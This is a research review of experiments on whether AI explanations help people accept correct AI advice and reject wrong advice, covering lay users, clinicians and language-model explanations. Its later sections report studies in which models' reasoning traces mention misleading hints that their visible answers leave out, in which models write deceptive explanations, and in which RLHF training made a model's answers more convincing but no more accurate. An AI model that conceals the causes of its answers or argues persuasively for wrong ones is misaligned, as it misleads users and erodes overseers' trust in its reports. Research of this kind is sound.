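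The two results are compatible because "hard" means different things in the two studies. A large maze takes much effort to solve, but it has one clear answer, and a drawn route makes that answer easy to check. A hard biography might describe a professor or a psychologist equally well, and more effort doesn't make the choice clearer. Highlighted words can remind a reader of what she would have noticed anyway, so they help her most when she could have decided alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest using these explanations for decisions that are easy but numerous, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation.

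The evidence is modest. The overall trend was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but when the researchers sorted the biographies by difficulty (easy, medium or hard), the increase in agreement with the AI's mistakes did not differ significantly between the two groups at any level. They also analysed only the cases the AI got wrong. People with highlights may have rejected more of its right answers too, which would mean they were more sceptical of the AI but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

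### Making people think first

Another approach is to keep the explanation the same and change how people use it. Doctors have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgments. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with AI advice. One group had to decide before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, another had to click a button to see it, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it.

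The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two further groups saw its suggestion and explanation right away, and one of them also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Another group had no AI.

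| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Explained advice shown at once | Explained advice with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance by 16 points without raising overall accuracy, so people must also have rejected more of the AI's correct advice. The figures imply that they accepted about 67% of its correct choices, compared with about 72% when they saw the advice immediately. Discernment, the gap between how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice, therefore rose from about 8 points to about 19, so their judgment did improve. But when the AI was wrong, people who had to stop and think still did much worse than people with no AI.

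These gains came from changing when and how people saw the advice. No group saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation helped. People who had to decide before seeing the advice might have done just as well with the suggestion alone.

On a five-point scale, people rated the designs that forced them to think slightly lower than advice shown at once, both for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) and for trust (3.72 against 3.91). Neither difference was significant, but people did find the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). Across all the designs, people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. In the final maze study, by contrast, people paid most for the explanation that best exposed mistakes. This difference makes sense because a highlighted route saves people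 effort, while a forced pause requires more of it.

Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether everyone benefited equally, using a short questionnaire to measure need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped people both high and low in need for cognition find the ingredient to remove, with gains of 21 and 17 points respectively. Only the high group improved significantly at giving the complete answer, which included the best replacement. Its score rose from 2% to 11%, while the low group's rose from 3% to 6%. The researchers worry that such designs mainly help people who already like to think hard, but the two groups' gains differ by only 4 to 6 points, so the evidence for this inequality is not strong.

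People may also think harder when an explanation leaves some of the work to them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations in two studies, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. In both, partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions.

### Explaining only when trust is too low or too high

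If explanations persuade people, showing them only to people who need persuading may help. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with university-educated laypeople answering two-option science questions and doctors choosing among four diagnoses. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

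Doctors' trust strongly predicted whether they accepted a diagnosis. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore showed people a short argument for the AI's answer when their trust was 4 or lower, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8. The language model GPT-4o wrote both. When trust was low, the supporting arguments reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% and raised accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, the counterarguments reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Always showing supporting arguments worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

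Srinivasan and Thomason also add the rates of overreliance and underreliance. The total equals one minus discernment, so a lower total means people are better at telling right advice from wrong. It fell by 9–38% with the supporting arguments and by 19–36% with the counterarguments, so the arguments did more than make the AI's advice more persuasive at some moments and less persuasive at others.

Two features of the design make these results hard to interpret. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but the main comparisons cover only moments when trust was low or high. What people had already seen from the AI affected when those moments occurred, so the low-trust moments in one group may differ from those in another. People who saw a supporting argument also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced inappropriate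 reliance when trust was high, so some of the benefit of explanations may come from the extra time.

The method also depends on people reporting their trust after every question. The researchers could not infer trust accurately enough from behaviour. Participants learned the right answer each time, which is rare outside a laboratory and gives people a reason to adjust their trust.

### Evidence without a recommendation

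*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that an AI should stop recommending answers in some settings. Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI. A doctor using such a system might suggest two possible conditions and see which of the patient's symptoms fit each, without learning which one the AI rates as more likely.

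Miller gives two reasons for AI systems to present evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. First, a recommendation takes control away from the person and tends to fix her attention on one option. Second, research on expert decision makers suggests that they use intuition to narrow the possibilities and then look for evidence for and against each one. Evidence about the options they are already considering fits this process, while an argument for the AI's choice also makes them work out why the AI chose it. Miller recommends this approach for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about.

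The proposal is a position paper and reports no experiment. Miller mentions asking an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, and only three chose Bluster. But the meal experiments showed that people's preferences are a poor guide to which design helps them decide.

Withholding the AI's recommendation prevents people from overrelying on it, but also keeps them from benefiting when it is correct. The pooled results showed that most of the gain from AI help comes from the AI's answers, so evaluative AI would have to improve people's own reasoning enough to make up for losing those answers. A fair test would compare people who saw evidence for and against each option with people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence.

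### Tasks without a checkable answer

All the experiments in this section used tasks with a known right answer that participants had some chance of recognising. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, and the doctors had the training to judge a diagnosis. Srinivasan and Thomason removed science questions with jargon that laypeople might not know. A forced pause only gives people time to use knowledge they already have.

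Fok and Weld connect this limit to older research on group problem solving. The psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos called an answer demonstrable if someone who has found it can show the others that it is right. The group must share a system such as arithmetic or a common vocabulary, and have enough information to reach the answer. Members who could not solve the problem must know enough to recognise a solution, and the member who solved it needs the ability, motivation and time to show them. Laughlin and Ellis found that a group needed only one member with the right answer on mathematical problems of this kind. Judgments of taste or value are at the other extreme. They have no demonstrably correct answer, and a group succeeds by reaching agreement.

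Many decisions made with AI help lie between these extremes. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical records. The AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. By the usual definition, a lender who accepted both predictions relied appropriately in one case and overrelied in the other, although she could not have told the cases apart. They propose asking instead whether she followed the judgment more likely to be right, her own or the AI's. An explanation might let her check that the AI used the applicant's correct income, but she cannot check whether he will repay.

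## Do trained professionals use explanations better?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were online workers or students who knew little about the subject. A radiologist, by contrast, knows what a lung lesion looks like, so she can overrule an AI that points to an ordinary rib as the reason for its diagnosis.

Testing whether explanations help professionals judge AI advice, rather than just follow it more often, requires cases in which the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain from explanations, but the experiment included only cases in which the AI's advice was right, so the gain may come only from increased reliance.

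### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the largest gains from explanations among professionals. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers, who averaged almost 14 years' experience, each inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as a missing component. Beside each photograph, they saw one of a faultless board and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Some also saw a heat map that marked where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. They had 35 minutes, or about 10 seconds per board.

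The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lesion. All the radiologists saw the AI's score, and some also saw a heat map of the regions that most affected the score.

In both experiments, a person who marked every image as normal would have been right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad cases a person catches and the share of good cases they clear.

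| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Accepted the AI's right answers | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answers | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
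| Discernment | 79.9 points | 95.5 points | 30.1 points | 32.9 points |

In the factory, heat maps cut the median error rate to a fifth. Workers who saw them accepted more of the AI's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, so their judgment improved. Nearly three quarters of them did better than the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. They took about five seconds per board, no longer than workers without heat maps.

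However, the AI's reported scores imply that it misjudged only about five of the 200 boards, so the results for its wrong answers are based on very few cases. Most of the gain came from workers who stopped overruling the AI when it was right. Heat maps prevented about ten such errors per worker, but helped workers catch only about 0.5 more AI mistakes each, on average.

The factory task was easy to verify because workers had a reference photograph of a faultless board. A heat map showed them where to look, and they could see at a glance whether the component there matched the photograph. Expertise seems to have mattered little. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers who had no experience of it, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 points for the factory workers.

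A heat map can draw radiologists' attention to a shadow, but they still have to decide whether it is a lesion, with no healthy version of the same chest to compare it with. Heat maps raised their acceptance of the AI's right answers by about 10 percentage points and of its wrong answers by about 7, so their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved by less than 3 points.

The AI was right on about 45 of the 50 X-rays, so agreeing with it more often improved the radiologists' accuracy. The two acceptance rates imply that their ordinary accuracy rose from about 71% to 79%. Accepting both right and wrong answers 10 percentage points more often would have produced the same gain. Senoner and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to experts following right predictions and overruling wrong ones more often, but this is true only of the factory workers.

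Heat maps still helped the radiologists by reducing their false alarms. The share of healthy X-rays they cleared rose from about 68% to 77%. They found 90% of the lesions with or without heat maps, while the AI alone found 71%.

### Advice from a faulty model

Deliberately giving professionals a faulty model is a harder test. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment that did this using descriptions of patients. Clinicians saw predictions from a sound model and a systematically biased one, with or without explanations that highlighted parts of an image.

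Senoner and colleagues cite a gain of 1.5 percentage points from explanations in this experiment. They suggest that the gain was smaller than the one they found because seeing biased predictions made clinicians trust the AI less. They may be right, but clinicians should trust a biased model less, and good explanations should help them see when to do so. A gain this small is little evidence that explanations undo the harm of a biased model.

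*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on clinicians, describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details made them less likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestions. The experimenters had designed the explanations by hand, so this result was not due to a poor method of generating them. The review also cites an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

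### Two studies of melanoma

Two experiments by overlapping teams reached different conclusions about dermatologists. In both, participants had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built an AI that gives the kinds of reasons a dermatologist would give. For example, it might list black dots at the edge of a lesion and outline the area where it detected them.

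In one study, 116 clinicians, almost all dermatologists, diagnosed the same images three times, with at least two weeks between rounds. They worked first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with its diagnosis and reasons. Their balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% alone to 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the reasons added. The gain from adding reasons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The AI alone scored 81% on its test images.

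The explanations did make clinicians about 12% more confident in their own diagnoses and increased their trust in the AI's diagnoses by about 18%. Clinicians trusted the AI just as much when its confidence was low.

Clinicians accepted 63.0% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when it gave no reasons and 67.9% when it did, a difference that could be due to chance. Their overall agreement with the AI rose from 77.1% to 79.5%, a statistically significant increase. If the AI was as accurate in the study as on its test images, their agreement with its right diagnoses rose only from about 80% to 82%. Explanations therefore probably did not help clinicians tell the AI's right diagnoses from its wrong ones, and may have made them slightly worse at it.

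Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a revised version of the AI while tracking participants' eyes. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with its reasons too. With the reasons, balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 scored the same.

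The researchers suggest several causes for the different result. In 2024, participants also had to rate their confidence and trust, which may have distracted them. The newer AI was more accurate (86.5% against 81%) and showed only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas the older one could show several, including doubtful ones. All of these are plausible, but the researchers made the changes together, so the experiments cannot show which mattered.

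A rough calculation from the reported p-values suggests that the difference between the two gains from explanations, 0.9 and 2.8 points, could also be due to chance.

A more serious weakness of both experiments is that everyone saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but the dermatologists might also have improved because they were more used to the task or the AI. Showing the explanations first to half the participants would have separated these effects from the effect of the explanations.

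The 2025 comparison of accuracy does not separate the AI's right diagnoses from its wrong ones, so part of the gain may come from reliance. In the eye-tracking analysis, which covered 753 diagnoses in each round, the dermatologists' agreement with the AI rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. With an AI that is right 86.5% of the time, an equal rise in agreement with its right and wrong diagnoses would add about 1.4 points to accuracy, half the reported gain.

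The eye-tracking data also show that dermatologists looked harder at images when they disagreed with the AI. Without explanations, their eyes settled on an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. Explanations gave them more to look at, but when the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference in eye movements between the rounds with and without explanations.

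A study of 35 neurosurgeons, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as one of the more reliable in their review, resembles the 2024 result. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the heat maps prompted were wrong. Ud Din and colleagues give no separate accuracy figures for scans on which the AI was wrong, so even this small gain might reflect greater agreement with the AI.

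### A diagnosis, a list or a chain of reasoning

Heat maps show where an AI found something but not why it matters, which written reasoning can explain. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal, each with a short description of the patient and at least one scan. The radiologists had to type a diagnosis rather than choose from a list.

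One group worked alone. The other three saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. One saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

| | Bare diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
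|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Accepted right diagnoses | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Accepted wrong diagnoses | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw this reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

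Radiologists who read the AI's reasoning accepted 30% of its wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw only a diagnosis. This does not support Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasoning helped them notice errors. The AI was also right on one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step, because asking a language model to reason can change its answer. Radiologists accepted over 90% of its right diagnoses when they came with step-by-step reasoning, so the extra correct case could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

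The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they kept only the cases on which the AI did equally well or badly in every format, radiologists scored about 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 90% with a bare diagnosis and 96% with the list. The reasoning no longer made a significant difference, but this restriction also excluded the cases in which the format mattered most. When they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the AI was correct, the step-by-step group still did better.

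The ranked list had a clearer and more worrying effect. Radiologists who saw it accepted most of the AI's wrong first choices. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. This may be part of the reason, but in three of the seven cases where the AI's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list, so the radiologists did not need to think of anything new.

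The radiologists had an average of almost 14 years' medical experience, yet every group scored lower than the AI alone.

### Reasons that make no medical sense

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied the quality of the AI's reasons. Eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 patients with type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and then with the dose and a list of the facts that had raised or lowered it most, such as recent blood sugar readings.

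The researchers compared each dose with one recommended by three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units when clinicians worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose and 0.89 when they also saw its reasons. The error with reasons was not significantly lower than with the AI's dose alone. The reasons did raise clinicians' confidence, from 7.79 out of 10 with the dose alone to 8.49.

For ten further tests, He and colleagues scrambled the reasons without telling the clinicians, so that facts appeared beside effects they could not plausibly have had. The explanations then helped less and sometimes did harm, as measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence. Junior clinicians were the most vulnerable.

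This suggests that the clinicians took in the content of the reasons. If any reason had been enough to reassure them, the scrambled ones should have worked as well as the real ones. But it also shows a danger. When a good dose comes with a nonsensical reason, a clinician may notice the nonsense and reject the dose, or miss it and adjust the dose for a bad reason.

The combined score does not show how much of the loss was in accuracy and how much in confidence. He and colleagues also did not separate the AI's good doses from its poor ones, so the experiment cannot show whether real reasons helped clinicians correct the AI. The result is only suggestive because the experiment had just eight clinicians and ten scrambled cases.

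### Experience and everyday practice

The evidence is mixed on whether more experienced professionals gain more from explanations. In the insulin study, clinicians with one to three years' experience improved when they saw the AI's dose and reasons, while those with four to six years' experience hardly changed. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians who worked more with dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin, gained slightly more from explanations. Those who rarely used it did best with the AI's diagnosis alone and lost the most when they also saw reasons. The 2025 study measured years in the job instead, and found no relationship between experience and gains from explanations.

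The kind of explanation may account for some of this. A list of blood sugar readings can remind a junior doctor of something a senior doctor has already considered, but a remark about the pattern of pigment in a mole helps only someone who can interpret it. None of these studies tested this idea.

Ud Din and colleagues found few studies that could answer this question. Of the 51 in their review, about two thirds involved ten or fewer clinicians, and only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two of the six found that explanations helped, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians accepted the AI's predictions 86% of the time, even though the researchers had included cases that it misclassified.

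Both studies with good results made clinicians compare alternatives. One showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heat map, and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. This fits the experiments with lay people, who noticed more of the AI's mistakes when shown similar examples than when shown lists of reasons.

Almost all of this research took place outside everyday practice, where professionals have less time and more at stake. In one exception, 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate AI's predictions with heat maps while they read chest X-rays for signs of Covid-19, but they did not change their diagnoses. Another study in clinical use, across three centres, reported significantly better diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues think the contrast suggests that the setting, the specialty and the design of the explanation all matter, but only four of the 51 studies they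 reviewed tested explanations in real or nearly real encounters with patients.

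## Are explanations written by language models different?

Someone who sees a heat map or a bar chart has to work out what it means for the decision. A language model instead writes sentences supporting its answer, usually without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, suggest that models do this because developers tune them on people's ratings, and people prefer longer and more detailed responses.

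A language model's explanation is an argument for its answer, and the model can write one for a wrong answer too. To prepare an experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph of supporting detail each time. These paragraphs resembled what ChatGPT wrote when the researchers asked it only the question.

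The text also does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer, although it often reads as if it does. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine took its responses to be at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, especially when it showed step-by-step working or cited sources. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, rejected the idea. One of them said developers had trained ChatGPT to give "answers that look like an explanation" because people find those useful.

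### How often does stated reasoning leave out the real cause?

Researchers usually test a model's stated reasoning by changing the input in a way that affects its answers, then checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions lowered models' accuracy by up to 36%. The models never mentioned the order in their explanations, and justified whichever option they had picked.

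Many recent models write a long stretch of working, often called a reasoning trace, before the answer that the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two texts in 12 models that anyone can download. Young gave the models 498 exam questions, each with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or leaked information. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to.

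In 55.4% of these cases, the trace mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have seen no mention of the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

The share of cases in which only the trace mentioned the hint ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. Where models mentioned the hint also varied with the type of hint. They mentioned a professor's opinion in both texts in 59% of the cases where they followed it, but when they used information that they should not have had, they mentioned it only in the trace 63% of the time.

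These rates are rough. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "leaked", which misses paraphrases, and a short answer is less likely than a long trace to contain a keyword. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, although a model might have made some of these mistakes without the hint. Still, 88% of the traces mentioned the hint compared with 33% of the answers, and these problems probably do not explain so large a gap.

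The gap matters because users often cannot read the trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of it instead.

Planted hints are an artificial test, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model misdescribed a short piece of code that returns a random number from 2 to 11, giving the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. The names had caused the mistake, so an explanation that left them out would not help anyone predict when the model will repeat it.

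Karvonen and colleagues ran their method on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning trace, including some where the trace was unfaithful. Their main tests used models without a trace, however, so these examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but it predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better than an agent that had only the transcript. Specialists therefore have no easy way to check a written explanation against what happened inside the model.

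Even a faithful explanation of a model's reasoning might not help a reader judge the answer. Across several models and sets of questions, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how unfaithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. An explanation can accurately describe the reasoning behind a wrong answer, or leave out the reasoning behind a correct one.

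### What fluent reasons do to reliance

Kim and colleagues tested this on 308 American adults, who each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered each question first. It was right on four of the eight, and participants got no feedback. The eight answers each person saw covered every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources.

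| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discernment | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% |

Discernment starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

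Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points (odds ratio about 1.8, p = 0.002) and with wrong answers by about 5 points. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two effects and conclude that explanations increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

Participants showed little sign of telling good arguments from bad ones when they rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. An explanation raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.5 when the answer was right, and from 2.8 to 5.5 when it was wrong. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without explanations or sources, they wanted to ask one about 71% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, but with an explanation, both figures fell to 28%.

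Theta was right only half the time, far less often than a current chatbot would be on questions this simple. With a more accurate AI, the same rise in agreement would have improved people's scores more, without making them any better at catching its mistakes.

An experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.1, had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with AI advice that was correct for 75% of the cars. Explanations produced the gains in appropriate reliance reported earlier, 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. These gains came from people following correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time with explanations compared with 69.9% without. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

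The researchers also showed some people the AI's conclusions from the car's photographs alone and from its specifications alone. People followed the AI's overall advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time either way. Across all the cars, people who saw the separate conclusions overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%).

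More persuasive wording does not seem to be what raises reliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot.

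Only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly above the level for predictions alone (p = 0.03), although the researchers had expected people to follow the AI more as the wording became more persuasive. The effect of the persuasive explanations narrowly missed significance. With the extremely persuasive ones, reliance fell back and people took longer to decide. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.44).

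The earlier finding that reliance increased mostly on wrong predictions comes from an exploratory analysis, and the unchanged accuracy is little further evidence for it. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if people had followed both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy would have risen by only 2 points. An experiment with 80 people per version could not reliably detect a change that small.

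Palod and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the text by choosing questions that their participants could not solve. Groups of 25 high-school graduates saw maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model. Half of the answers were right. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The table shows four of the groups, with the rates for wrong answers calculated from the reported accuracy figures.

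| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% | 12 points |
| Explanation written afterwards | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards each raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and acceptance of wrong answers by 2 to 5 points. These figures suggest that people became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the study concludes that both kinds of text make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Each group made only about 200 judgments, and the gain in accuracy, from 54% to 60% at most, could be due to chance. Participants rated the traces and summaries as the least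 helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

Together, these results suggest that written explanations raise acceptance of right answers a little more than acceptance of wrong ones. The GPT-4o experiment suggests the opposite, and none of the experiments shows a clear gain in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated a language model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

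Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied news headlines that an AI had classified as true or false. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did, but they were less persuasive when their reasons did not logically support the AI's verdict.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model on human approval made its answers more convincing to people but no more accurate. After the training, evaluators accepted more of its wrong answers.

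### Sources and evidence

The clickable sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment worked differently from the explanations, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong answers by 10 (p = 0.002 for the difference between the two effects). Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the benefit. People agreed with wrong answers 77% of the time when they saw both, compared with 68% when they saw only the sources.

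People clicked on at least one source in only 26% of the cases where sources were available, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so clicking may not explain the whole difference.

The sources also came from a search engine, and Kim and colleagues found them to be real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the sources could contradict Theta when it was wrong. Several participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so irrelevant or invented links might make people rely more on wrong answers.

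*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared source text with explanations as aids for checking answers that an AI had extracted from documents. Some participants had the full document, some had the passages that a search tool ranked as most relevant, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages did about as well as people with the full document, and worked faster. People with the explanations were also fast, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

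In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence inside the task, so people did not have to follow a link. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open with a click. A third of the participants also read an explanation of the verdict, and another third read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

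About 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants said they based their decision on the evidence 68% of the time and on the AI's explanation 52% of the time.

People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The explanations did not significantly change this, and discernment was 37 to 39 points in all three groups. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can check the evidence. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show that having it prevented overreliance.

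The explanations led people to read less. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. An explanation may have saved these readers some unnecessary work, but a reader who stops there will miss any contradicting evidence it leaves out.

The set-up may also have made people pay more attention to the AI. In an early version, participants judged whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Several read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim.

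### Finding the error in visible reasoning

A written explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong by contradicting itself. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did this. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not (p = 0.002). Si and colleagues found a similar effect in a smaller fact-checking experiment. But Kim and colleagues did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, and they occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have made people more suspicious.

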